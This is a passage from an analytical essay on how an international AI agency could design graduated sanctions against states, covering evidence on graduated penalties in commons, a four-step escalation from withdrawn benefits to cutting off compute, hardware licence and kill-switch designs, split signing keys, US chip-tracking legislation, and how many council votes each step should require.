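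All this assumes that only violators suffer sanctions. Edward Green and Robert Porter studied what happens without that assumption in a 1984 paper on cartels. Each firm in their model sees the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price may mean that someone is cheating by producing too much, or that customers are buying less. The firms deter cheating by agreeing that whenever the price falls below a certain level, they will all compete hard for a fixed period and then go back to limiting output. Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, but price wars still break out when demand is weak, because cheating would be profitable if the firms ignored low prices.

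An agency with poor monitoring would be in a similar position. If violators are sanctioned 45% of the time and honest countries 5% of the time, a violation raises a country's risk of being sanctioned by only 40 percentage points. To deter violations, a violator's loss from the sanction must then be at least two and a half times its gain from the violation. Green and Porter's result supports sanctions that expire after a fixed period, since some will fall on innocent countries. It also supports making closer inspection step 1. The firms in the model could not investigate one another, but an agency can, and doing so would improve the evidence for any harsher sanction.

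### Small fines first

The best-known argument for rising penalties comes from the study of pastures and fisheries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom examined what long-lived communities had in common when they shared a resource that any member could overuse. One of her eight design principles was graduated sanctions, under which other members, or officials who answer to them, penalise rule-breakers according to the seriousness and context of the offence.

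*Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) points out that Ostrom stressed how forgiving the communities' sanctions were at first. Members sometimes break a rule through error or hardship. A small fine reminds the offender that others are watching and reassures the other members that they are not the only ones obeying. By contrast, game theorists had tended to assume that shared resources needed a "grim trigger", under which one member's overuse leads all the others to overuse the resource in retaliation.

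De Moor and colleagues reprint a 1621 rule from the Dutch common of Exel, where some people were keeping too many sheep. For each extra sheep, the owner paid six stuivers (small coins) for the first offence and twelve for the second. For the third, the assembly would set the amount. The fine for an overrun in a training run can likewise grow with both the size of the excess and the number of offences.

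Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite reached a similar design by studying how regulators deal with companies. Their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992) describes enforcement as a pyramid. Regulators do most of their work at the base, by persuasion. If that fails, they move up through warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspending a licence and finally revoking it. They move back down when the company cooperates. In their theory, severe powers are useful even if seldom used, because a company is more likely to listen to a polite request from an official who could close it. If the council of fifteen could never get the votes for step 4, its warnings would lose some of their force too.

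Ayres and Braithwaite's approach depends on repeated dealings. An inspector who visits the same factory every year learns whether its managers are careless or dishonest and can adjust. An AI agency might learn the same about a government's officials through frequent reports and inspections, but it might see only one attempt at a concealed frontier run.

### What the studies found

The fullest test of Ostrom's principles is *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010), which collected 91 studies and coded 77 cases of communities managing forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. Thirty-six cases had enough information on both graduated sanctions and long-term success. Of the 20 communities with graduated sanctions, 13 (65%) succeeded, compared with four of the 16 (25%) without them. A link at least this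 strong would appear about 2% of the time if sanctions and success were unrelated.

The correlation was a moderate 0.40, where 1 is a perfect match, and it ranked eighth among the 11 principles and parts of principles that Cox and colleagues tested. The strongest correlation, 0.79, was for having monitors who were members of the community or answered to it. If this carries over to AI at all, members should worry about who appoints and supervises the inspectors before they worry about the exact scale of penalties.

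The comparison also doesn't show whether communities without graduated sanctions had uniform penalties or no working penalties at all. Success may also have made orderly punishment possible, since people who trust one another find it easier to agree on fines. One study in the review helps with this. Three communities in Maharashtra, India, all had graduated penalties for forest offences on paper, but only the one that managed its forest successfully applied them strictly. Another study described villages in Zimbabwe where people preferred to spend time reaching consensus on water use rather than impose sanctions.

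De Moor and colleagues are more sceptical. They examined the written rules of 24 historical commons, ten Dutch, seven Spanish and seven English, over several centuries. The share of graduated sanctions was 7% in the Dutch commons, 1% in the Spanish and zero in the English. Fewer than half the rules in the Netherlands and Spain came with any sanction, while English manorial courts attached a penalty to 79% of theirs. Dutch and Spanish users had more say over their own rules than English users did.

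This is good evidence that a shared resource can last for centuries without graduated penalties. It is weaker evidence that such penalties do no good, because the sample includes only commons that lasted, and informal punishments left no trace in the archives. De Moor and colleagues also conclude that commoners kept graduated sanctions mainly for immediate threats. Their chief example, the common of Coevorden, seems to be weak support for "mainly", since only 25 of its 99 graduated sanctions dealt with three such threats, including unburied animals and broken fences.

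*Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2023) reports an experiment in which players drew on a shared resource and could punish one another. The severity of graduated sanctions depended on a player's earlier violations, while that of strict sanctions did not. In some versions the players chose the type of sanction, and in others the experimenters imposed it. Graduated sanctions worked better in the long term, and the results partly supported letting players choose. The experiment is the most direct evidence for Ostrom's principle, but its players, unlike states, couldn't withdraw from a treaty or build their own supply of chips.

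*Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment* (Couto, Pacheco and Santos, 2020) presents a mathematical model that is closer to the AI problem because it includes a shared disaster. Players can contribute to preventing the disaster, contribute and also pay a tax for an institution that punishes free-riders, or do neither. If too few contribute, everyone in the group may lose everything. Couto and colleagues compared a fixed fine with one that rose with the number of free-riders, keeping the average fine the same. When the risk of disaster was low, groups were more than three times as successful if both the fine and the tax were graduated. Graduating the fine alone increased contributions but persuaded few extra players to pay for enforcement.

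The "graduated" fine in Couto and colleagues' model depends on how common free-riding is, not on a player's own record, so the equivalent would be an agency that got tougher on everyone as violations spread. They also cite a 2013 model by Shimao and Nakamaru in which strict punishment did better among players linked in a network. Because the modelling results depend a good deal on the game, I would put more weight on the laboratory and field evidence, though that evidence is modest.

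### When one offence may be too many

The people of Exel could start with a fine of six stuivers because a few extra sheep would not ruin a pasture. Those who fear superintelligence think a single concealed project might do irreversible harm, and if they are right, a small fine for a first offence would be absurd. None of the studies of commons tested graduated sanctions against this kind of danger.

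The objection applies to penalties that rise only with repetition. As Cox and colleagues describe the principle, sanctions can also increase with the severity of a violation, so a serious first offence can start high on the scale. Commoners sometimes did this. Spanish villages varied the penalty with circumstances, and Dutch villages were more likely to attach a sanction to rules about resources that do not grow back, such as peat. The council of fifteen could combine severity and repetition as follows.

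| Violation | First time | If it continues or happens again |
|---|---|---|
| Late report | Written warning | Step 1 |
| Training run slightly over the limit | Step 1 | Step 2 |
| Refused inspection | Step 2 | One step higher at each missed deadline |
| Concealed large run | Step 3 | Step 4 |

If the penalty for refusing an inspection never went above step 2, a government hiding a large run would refuse, because discovery would bring step 3. Raising the penalty at each deadline removes the advantage of refusing but still gives an innocent government time to negotiate a visit that protects its secrets.

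Even if penalties start high, no sanction can outweigh a large enough prize. In the deterrence formula, *G* might be permanent superiority over every rival. The War on the Rocks article argues similarly that a country has little reason to accept monitoring if it expects a lead in AI to be decisive and lasting. Such a government may also expect that nobody will be able to enforce anything against it once it has the model. The threat of punishment after it succeeds cannot deter it, so graduated sanctions could only make the attempt more likely to fail, by cutting off chips before training is finished.

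There may be very little time to raise penalties in steps. A data centre with 100,000 H100s at 40% of top speed could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about seven hours, far too quickly for any council to meet. When to skip steps is a question for emergency powers. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP on the same machines would take more than nine months. A looser limit gives inspectors longer to notice a violation, but it also permits much more capable models.

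The agency can gain time by penalising preparations for a concealed training run. A government planning one must first divert chips, falsify records or keep inspectors out. If each of these counts as a serious violation in its own right, the council can act before a dangerous model exists. But it will sometimes punish a country whose officials merely lost track of their chips.

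## What each step withdraws and how it would be carried out

The council's votes would take effect at different speeds. A model's provider can close an account within an hour, while an embargo on new chips may take a year to have a noticeable effect. The technology that would let the council switch off a country's chips directly is still at the design stage.

### Step 1: benefits and inspections

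At step 1 the target loses benefits of membership, such as technical help, and inspectors visit more often. The agency can do this with its own staff and budget. How much the target minds depends on what the agency offers. A rich country would hardly notice losing a few training courses, but under Forethought's plan countries would receive a share of the profits from AI, and an agency that made such payments could withhold one.

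The agency could easily return withheld money if it kept the money in a separate account until the violation ended. Extra inspections are harder to undo because inspectors cannot forget what they saw, and a government may care more about that than about the money. These measures would harm few people outside the target's government and laboratories. But inspectors can visit only sites they know about, and the agency has no benefits to withdraw from a state that never joined.

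### Step 2: the newest models

At step 2 the provider cuts off the target's hosted access to the newest frontier models by closing its accounts or refusing its requests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of controlling AI through its hardware and rates how ready each one is. Cutting off cloud customers is one of the few enforcement measures in the review that work today, because cloud companies already suspend accounts routinely. A company that serves its own model can do the same.

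Firms whose software sends requests to the model would be affected by the loss of access within hours. The provider can restore access just as fast, though customers who have moved to another supplier may not come back. The provider loses revenue, and so do foreign firms that buy services from the target's businesses.

If the target is a country, the provider has to know which of its customers are there, which would require identity checks like those banks run on people opening accounts. Ansari considers such checks straightforward for a single provider and expects coordination to be the difficulty, because a customer refused by one company can try another or move to a country with looser rules.

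Step 2 does nothing about model weights that a developer has already published. Each downloaded copy is complete and can run on a machine with no internet connection, and deleting one does not affect the others. Nobody has a reliable list of the copies, since users can remove the data that shows where a file came from. If the developer later discovers a fault, it can only publish a new version and hope that people switch.

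A published model would make step 2 almost harmless to the target at first, but the council can still withhold the next model, so the sanction would have more effect as newer hosted models improved on the published one. The target could narrow the gap by fine-tuning its copy, which means training it a little further for a particular purpose. According to Ansari, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training.

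### Step 3: new chips and large training runs

Step 3 combines an embargo on new chips with a refusal to permit large training runs.

Export offices and customs officers in the countries that make chips enforce the embargo. The target's installed chips keep running, because they need electricity, cooling and software but no continuing permission from their manufacturer.

The embargo does its damage by limiting a country to the chips it already has while other countries add more. Suppose a country owned just enough chips for a frontier training run when the embargo began. If the compute used in frontier runs kept doubling every six months, those chips would supply only a quarter of what a frontier run needed after one year and a sixteenth after two. A country about to build its first large data centre would suffer sooner because it would have no existing stock of chips to use.

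Exporters can lift an embargo in a day, but the target then has to wait for deliveries behind other buyers. Chipmakers lose sales in the meantime. Nvidia made $2.4 billion selling less advanced chips to the China region in the three months to October, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Bloomberg, early December 2026). An embargo also has no direct effect on chips the target makes itself. To slow that production, exporters would have to withhold chipmaking machines or the engineers who maintain them. Withholding maintenance is one of the few kinds of embargo that can damage equipment already in place.

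A refused training permit takes effect much faster. Planned training runs cannot start, and those in progress have to stop. Developers regularly save the state of a run, so they could resume later with little lost except time. Enforcement is difficult because the same chips can train new models or run old ones, and step 3 still allows the target to run old models.

One possible answer is to slow the connections between chips. During training, thousands of chips must exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model's weights, while a chip answering a customer's question sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. They think this would probably require only minor changes to existing equipment. Each group could run existing models, but many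 groups could not efficiently train a large one together. Inspectors would need access to the building but would not have to read any code.

Ansari is less hopeful about this kind of limit. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. These models are small by frontier standards, and it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. If they do, slower connections will delay a determined government but not stop it.

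### Step 4: general compute

At step 4 the target loses computing power for ordinary purposes. The council can do this in three ways: foreign cloud companies can close the target's accounts, an authority can let the licences on its chips expire, or its data centres can be shut down. Only the first is possible today without help from the government that hosts the machines, and it affects only rented computing power.

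People would feel the effects within hours or days. Technicians could restart most of the machines quickly when the sanction ended, but that wouldn't undo the harm from a delayed diagnosis or a company's bankruptcy. Customers in other countries would also suffer if they used data centres on the target's territory.

The council could exempt hospitals and other essential users, but these users often share data centres, and even individual chips, with everyone else. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss building exemptions into the hardware. A chip in a sufficiently small group could always run any program, and any chip could always run certain models that an authority had once approved as safe. They compare these permanent permissions to a bill of rights, but expect that they would be very hard to build into early versions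 of the hardware.

Slowing the chips down instead of shutting them off would be a cruder way to spare essential services. Ansari describes a RAND Corporation design in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. A data centre with 100,000 such chips would keep the computing power of 1,000, which might be enough for emergency services if its operator gave them priority.

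The times in this table are rough judgements.

| Sanction | Who carries it out | When it hurts | How easily it is reversed | Who else it harms | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: benefits and inspections | The agency | Weeks or months | Easily, apart from what inspectors have learned | Few people | Undeclared sites; non-members |
| Step 2: newest models | Model providers | Hours | Within a day, if customers return | The provider; firms that rely on the models | Published weights; uncooperative providers |
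| Step 3: new chips | Exporting states | Months or years | The ban ends quickly, but the target has fallen behind | Chipmakers; researchers | Installed chips; home-made chips |
| Step 3: training permits | The agency and data-centre operators | At once for a planned run | Easily, by resuming from saved work | The developer's partners and investors | Secret runs; small improvements to old models |
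| Step 4: general compute | Cloud companies, licence authorities, host states | Hours or days | Machines restart, but some harm is permanent | The public, including foreign customers | Unlicensed chips; data centres under a host state's protection |

### A licence that runs out

After a vote, most of these measures depend on a chain of people. The council notifies governments, each government instructs an office, and an official tells a company to stop. Anyone in the chain can delay or refuse. Several engineers have proposed a shorter route, using chips that stop working unless someone keeps renewing their authorization.

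*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives one of the most detailed designs. The manufacturer would place thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout each AI chip. Each block would control a simple operation that the chip needs to work.

1. When the chip is switched on, each block has a usage allowance of zero and keeps its part of the chip idle.
2. The block generates a large random number, called a nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to the authority that issues licences.
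3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with a secret key and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. If the allowance reaches zero before a new licence arrives, the block stops its part of the chip.

The signature relies on public-key cryptography, in which one key makes signatures and a different key checks them. Only the checking key is on the chip, so someone who took the chip apart couldn't use what they found to produce a new licence. Because each licence matches one nonce, the owner can't reuse an old one. 10,000 of the blocks would take up about 0.5% of the space on an Nvidia H100.

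To impose a sanction, the authority stops signing new licences. How soon the chips stop depends on how long each licence lasts. If a licence covers seven days of continuous use and a country's chips renew evenly through the week, half of them would stop within three and a half days of the decision, and all within seven. Lightly used chips would last longer, because each licence covers a set number of operations rather than days.

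Shorter licences would make the sanction faster, but they would also make it more likely that a broken cable or a computer failure at the authority would stop innocent users' chips. Petrie therefore suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or even couriers carrying storage devices as a backup. The secret key is another risk, because a thief who copied it could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable every chip that depended on it.

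Because each licence is for a particular device, the authority can also refuse licences selectively. Aarne and Petrie apply this to a government that claims to have lost some of its chips. The authority could refuse licences for only the missing chips, which would make them useless if the government had hidden them, without depriving an honest government of anything it still had. This would be a good response to the doubtful cases where poor records are the only evidence of a concealed training run.

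A licence of this kind is not precise enough for step 3, however, because it does not control what a chip is used for. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes firmware (the basic software built into a device) that has the same limitation, because it is meant only to enable or disable a chip. To ban large training runs while allowing ordinary work, the council would need chips that could tell the two apart.

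Aarne and Petrie propose sealing a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip. It would enforce a set of rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs, and accept new rules only if the required governments had signed them. In the basic version, all members of a small group of major states must sign any change. Each set of rules expires after a period such as three months, but a majority of the group can extend it if the states cannot agree on a new one. If the rules are neither replaced nor extended, the chips lock down or fall back to a restrictive minimum.

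### Splitting the key

Whoever holds the secret key used to sign licences can overrule the council, whatever the treaty's voting rules. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which is about controlling AI agents rather than treaties, makes this point by treating the keyholder as the real governing authority. If one official kept the key in a safe, that official could ignore the council's vote.

Cryptographers can divide a key so that any *t* of *n* holders can use it together, but fewer than *t* cannot. Adi Shamir published the classic method in 1979, and the two-of-three case can be done by hand. If the secret is 7, one can draw the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, which crosses the vertical axis at 7, and give each holder one point on it.

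| Holder | Point on the line |
|---|---|
| A | *x* = 1, *y* = 10 |
| B | *x* = 2, *y* = 13 |
| C | *x* = 3, *y* = 16 |

Any two holders can draw the line through their points and see where it crosses the axis. B and C, for example, find that *y* rises by 3 for each step in *x*, so going back two steps from 13 gives 7. One holder alone learns nothing useful, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and slightly different arithmetic. To require ten holders out of 15, they replace the line with a curve that takes ten points to determine.

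With this method, somebody has the whole key once the holders have combined their points, and might use it again. Alternatively, each member could have a separate key and the chip could count signatures. Petrie recommends an arrangement of this kind, in which several independent parties must cooperate, so that a single theft is not enough.

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a program that counts signatures on orders to halt AI agents. When the rule required two signatures, the program rejected an order with only one, as well as all 1,000 attempts that paired a genuine signature with a forged one. The mathematics predicts these results, but they don't show whether 15 governments can each keep a key safe from theft, bribery and carelessness.

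### Off unless renewed

Requiring more signatures makes it harder to shut down a default-on chip, which works until it receives a valid order to stop, but easier to shut down a default-off chip, which works only while somebody renews its licence.

With default-on chips, the council's voting threshold is also the number of signatures needed to stop a chip, so if step 4 needs 12 votes, the chip stops when it receives 12 signatures. But as Petrie explains, nobody can reliably send a stop order to a shielded chip in an unknown location with no internet connection. Petrie's design is default-off because an offender could easily avoid a default-on sanction this way.

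With default-off chips, members cut off a country by refusing to sign its licence renewal. If a renewal needs *t* signatures out of 15, any 16 − *t* members can stop the chips. Raising the renewal threshold therefore makes sanctions easier. If renewal needs ten signatures, for example, six hostile members can shut down a country's computers. To require *k* votes for a sanction, drafters should set the renewal threshold at 16 − *k*, so for a sanction that needs 12 votes, any four members must be able to renew the licence.

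Aarne and Petrie describe the extreme case, in which a licence from any one of a group of major states is enough to allow chip shipments. Shipments then stop only if every state in the group refuses, so each of them can protect anyone it chooses.

The two systems differ even when the numbers match. An absent or undecided member counts against a sanction in an ordinary vote, but helps a default-off sanction by not signing the renewal. Secrecy also becomes a problem. If exactly 12 members vote for a sanction and four signatures can renew the licence, the three members who opposed it need only one of the 12 to change its mind privately to keep the target's chips running.

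Aarne and Petrie worry about a similar trick, in which a few states secretly extend an old set of rules after publicly agreeing to a stricter one. They tentatively suggest keeping each state's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting approvals. They leave the details to further research.

Default-off chips create a worse danger if one state can block their renewal by refusing to sign. A state that had bypassed the restrictions on its own chips could refuse to renew everyone else's and become the only country with working chips. This is why Aarne and Petrie let a majority extend existing rules. But in a group of three, two members are a majority, and they could both refuse to sign until the third met their demands.

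### MacAskill's two thresholds

MacAskill's plan, published by Forethought, uses separate controls for the model and the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights, if technically feasible, and give each founding member part of them. Two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, would have to agree to decrypt the weights, so any four could prevent it. The leaders of all the founding members would also have access to kill switches that would shut down the project's data centres.

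The plan does not specify whether one government could use a kill switch alone. If it could, one founding member could stop the machines, while decrypting the model would take six. If all nine had to act together, the United States could block any shutdown by refusing, which would defeat the switches' main purpose of guarding against an American takeover. The intended rule is therefore probably that one member, or at least a small group, can act.

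MacAskill's project would therefore be hard to start and easy to stop, while the council of fifteen would need its largest majority to stop a country's computers. The two rules suit different situations, because MacAskill's members would be switching off their own project's machines and would bear most of the consequences themselves, whereas Step 4 would disrupt another country's banks and hospitals. Even so, if one government could use a kill switch alone, it would have a powerful threat in any quarrel with the others.

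A model has to be decrypted before it can run, so a split key protects a stored model much better than one already in use. If the host seized a data centre while the model was running, the other members would have to rely on the kill switches.

### What works in 2026

Ansari rates account closures, export controls and physical inspections as available now, along with licensing rules that depend on developers reporting their own training runs. With these, the council could carry out most of steps 1 to 3 against a target open to inspection. Ansari rates software that estimates a chip's location as close to ready. The software measures how long the chip takes to answer messages from computers at known places.

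Hardware off-switches, remote disablement and licences enforced by the chip still need research and development. Joint cryptographic approval of training runs, in which several governments must sign before a run can begin, is in the lowest category, "speculative", and nobody has built a prototype.

Ansari cites an estimate that controls on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. Ansari puts the total at six to eight years or more, so a programme that began in 2027 would finish in 2033 at the earliest. Imposing such controls is possible because chipmaking is concentrated in a few firms. That concentration could have weakened by about 2032 on Ansari's pessimistic estimate, or by 2036 on the more optimistic one.

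Others have hoped to move faster. The 2024 firmware design was meant to be deployed within a year, ideally through an update to chips that customers already owned. Also in 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Neither timeline is impossible, but in April 2026 Ansari still rated chip-enforced licences as being at the research stage. The rating is one researcher's reading of published work, without an expert panel, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private.

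An update would also need the owner's cooperation. A government that expects a sanction has a strong reason not to update its old chips, so the agency would have to make the update a condition of membership long before any dispute. Until then, Scher and Thiergart argue, people can often make up for the technology's limits. Inspectors who live near a data centre and can enter it at any time don't have to rely on data reported by the chips.

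### American chip laws and Chinese objections

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, is the nearest thing to a legal requirement for such mechanisms. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or check the inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad, to stop buyers from diverting them to countries such as China. According to Eastland, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed in early December 2026 to include the bill in the annual defence legislation. Congress had not yet passed it, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

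The requirement may turn out to be mild. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-lawyer, quotes the version that a House committee approved in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to act and lists periodic audits at the buyer's site as one acceptable method. Rehman mainly objects that operators could prepare for regular audits but not for random ones.

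The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether location tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster's account has become more believable since Nvidia announced that it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track the location of its chips for American audits.

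The Act's tracking requirement would help an agency find chips but not switch them off. American law is moving towards controlling installed chips in another way. Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that a Commerce Department rule, in force since 19 November, reaches some chips that foreign data centres have already installed. If a customer's head office is in China, the operator may need a licence before providing it with a large amount of computing power from those chips. They keep working either way, but the operator may have to turn away the customer.

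China has objected even to the suspicion of a remote switch. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, after American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any back door or kill switch. China's concern is understandable, because a country whose economy runs on imported chips would give whoever controlled the switch leverage in every later dispute, including those unrelated to AI.

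Ansari expects many chip-importing states to resist for this reason, and considers remote disablement politically speculative even though the technical obstacles are smaller. Dividing the key might help. If any one of several major states, including China, could renew a licence, nobody could switch off China's chips without its consent, but step 4 would then be useless against China.

China would also want proof that the chips contained no hidden second switch. Aarne and Petrie suggest building two security processors into each device, one made by each rival bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. They say this might, for example, raise overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Both sides would still have to trust the case around the processors, or put one side's case inside the other's.

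### Who guards the building

If the council orders a data centre to shut down, the state that hosts it can forbid the operator to comply, expel the agency's staff and post guards at the door. A kill switch inside the building then works only if someone there is willing to use it. A switch operated over the internet fails if the host cuts the connection and the machines stay on by default. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), another review of ways to enforce AI agreements, considers only whether each method is technically feasible. It sets aside sovereignty, which is the main obstacle when a host government intends to disobey.

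Default-off chips would weaken the host's position, because guards can't renew a licence. The host might instead try to defeat the security blocks. Ansari thinks a state with specialised laboratories could alter individual chips, but not plausibly thousands of them one at a time. The greater risk is that a state interferes with the design or manufacture of a whole production run. Because no design will keep out every government, Ansari thinks the aim should be chips that reveal tampering to later inspectors. However, a host that has expelled the inspectors may not care about leaving evidence.

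A state that can make its own advanced chips can also escape the mechanism, more slowly, by building new chips without it. Aarne and Petrie point out that this takes time and gives other countries a chance to respond, if they notice.

The founding agreement therefore has to specify where the data centres will be. Forethought's plan would put half of the project's compute in the United States and half in other founding countries, so that no single host could seize all of it. An agency could spread licensed data centres in the same way, but most large machines already exist, and the United States has the bulk of their computing power. If the United States refused to carry out step 4 against an American company, the other members could close the company's accounts on their own territory and withhold whatever parts and equipment they supply, but they could do very little about the machines already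 running in the United States.

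## Why a harsher step might need a larger majority

In the 15-member council, step 1 might need 8 votes and the harsher step 4 might need 12. Economists have given two arguments for this kind of gap. The first is that a government that could lose a great deal in a vote wants it to be hard for the others to outvote it. The second is that a group that may have the facts wrong should want wider agreement before it does something very harmful. The second argument can be used to calculate how many votes to require, though on some assumptions that number falls as the danger grows.

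### The cost of being outvoted

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the argument about protection in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person choosing a voting rule before he knows which decisions will come up or which side he will be on. He weighs external costs, which are the harm that other people's decisions will do to him, against decision-making costs, which are the time and effort of getting agreement. As more people have to agree, external costs fall and decision-making costs rise. External costs reach zero at unanimity, because he can then veto anything that would hurt him. He picks the rule that makes their sum smallest.

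As the required majority grows, the time and effort needed to reach a decision rise slowly at first and then very steeply. If a proposal needs nine votes out of 15 and one member asks too much for its support, the others can turn to another member. If it needs all 15, any member can block it and so can demand most of the benefit in exchange for its vote. For example, a member with little interest in AI might demand a trade concession before supporting step 4 if that step required unanimity.

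Invented numbers can illustrate how the best voting threshold changes with the severity of a sanction. Let *H* be the harm a sanction would do to a member, and suppose that when a decision needs *k* votes, the member's chance of being outvoted is (15 − *k*)/15. Suppose also that the burden of reaching the decision is 60/(16 − *k*), which is 7.5 at a bare majority and 60 at unanimity. The sum of this burden and the member's expected harm is lowest at eight votes if *H* is 14, at 11 votes if *H* is 36 and at 13 votes if *H* is 100. A member should therefore accept more bargaining in return for protection from a harsher sanction.

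Buchanan and Tullock reached the same conclusion about property. They expected people to insist on near-unanimity before a community could take away rights it had already recognised. Their example was a zoning board, which may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours before it changes the permitted use of a plot of land. They added that a person who cannot get a strict enough rule may prefer that the community have no power over the matter at all. This may be the most practical reason for a high threshold at step 4. A government that would never join an agency able to shut its data centres by eight votes to seven might join one that needed 12 votes, and the agency cannot apply even step 1 to a government that has not joined.

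They gave a bare majority no special status and saw little reason to prefer 51% to 49%, so the eight-vote threshold for step 1 needs its own justification.

The same argument can also support a smaller majority. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock treat a failure to act together as a failure to remove a harm, and they count the value of agreements never reached among the costs of bargaining. If delay in the example above were four times as costly, a harm of 100 would call for ten votes instead of 13. According to *The Costs of Decision-Making*, bargaining costs are the only rational economic reason for accepting anything short of unanimity. An agency that exists because its members fear a disaster would have to give these costs a lot of weight.

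Posner and Sykes apply the same trade-off to states, in a passage quoted in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*. A larger supermajority makes decisions harder to reach because more states must agree, but it reduces exploitation because fewer states can be outvoted. Their *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (2014) attributes the problems of international organizations mainly to the difficulty of designing a rule that both allows efficient decisions and protects members' legitimate interests, and less to great powers or weak international law.

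States also fit Buchanan and Tullock's assumptions rather badly. They assume that a person choosing a voting rule doesn't know whether he will usually win or lose, and they warned that their analysis has little relevance to a society split into predictable coalitions, one of which starts with a clear advantage. The United States and China know roughly which members of a council would side with them. A country with most of the world's large AI machines also knows that it has more to lose at step 4 than a country with none. Each government would therefore argue for the threshold that suited it. The theory explains why they might all want a higher threshold for step 4, but not how high it should be.

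### Votes as evidence

We can calculate a specific threshold if we assume that the members all want to punish real violators and spare the innocent, but that each sometimes misjudges the evidence. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, worked out how a decision-maker should combine the yes-or-no opinions of several fallible advisers. Their answer also holds for a committee whose members share interests.

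Let each of *n* members judge correctly with probability *a* whether a violation took place, and let *r* be the probability of a violation before anybody votes, so the odds of guilt start at *r* to 1 − *r*. A member who is right 70% of the time votes yes for 70% of guilty countries and 30% of innocent ones, so each yes vote multiplies the odds of guilt by 70/30, or in general by *a*/(1 − *a*). Each no vote divides them by the same amount. Opposite votes therefore cancel out, and *k* yes votes and *n* − *k* no votes together multiply the starting odds by (*a*/(1 − *a*))<sup>2*k* − *n*</sup>.

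The council should impose the sanction when the final odds are at least *C*, the harm from a wrongful sanction divided by the harm from a missed violation. This is the earlier standard of proof, *W*/(*W* + *M*), written as odds. Taking logarithms and solving for *k* gives the number of yes votes needed:

*k* ≥ *n*/2 + ln[*C*(1 − *r*)/*r*] / (2 ln[*a*/(1 − *a*)])

Suppose each of the council's fifteen members is right 70% of the time and, before the vote, the probability of a violation is 50%. If a wrongful sanction is ten times as bad as a missed violation, the formula gives 8.86, so the council needs nine votes. The table gives the results for other ratios and how often each threshold would lead to a sanction. All the figures are illustrative.

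| Harm of a wrongful sanction ÷ harm of a missed violation | Votes needed | Chance of sanctioning a guilty country | Chance of sanctioning an innocent country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 5 | 99.9% | 48% |
| 1 | 8 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 9 | 87% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 11 | 52% | 0.07% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 30% | 0.01% |

A bare majority is the best rule when the two mistakes are equally bad and the evidence beforehand is evenly balanced. The council could also use the last four rows to set thresholds of 8, 9, 11 and 12 votes for its four steps. The thresholds rise slowly because agreement among independent judges is strong evidence. For example, a vote of 11 to 4 raises the odds of guilt to about 377 to 1.

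But step 4 needs a larger majority than step 1 only if the harm from using it wrongly grows faster than the harm from failing to use it, because *C* is the ratio of the first harm to the second. A harsher sanction raises only the first harm, but the council would consider step 4 mainly for concealed frontier runs, and a violation that serious raises the second harm too. If both harms grow a thousandfold, *C* stays the same and step 4 needs the same eight votes as step 1.

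If missing a concealed run would be a hundred times worse than punishing an innocent country, as people who fear extinction may believe, five votes are enough, so the sanction should take effect unless 11 members oppose it. With five in favour and ten against, the chance that the country is guilty is only 1.4%, and the rule would sanction nearly half of the innocent countries brought before it. Scher and colleagues went further and let a single government act. A drafter who finds the five-vote rule absurd probably disputes the size of the danger, because the rule follows from the hundred-to-one ratio.

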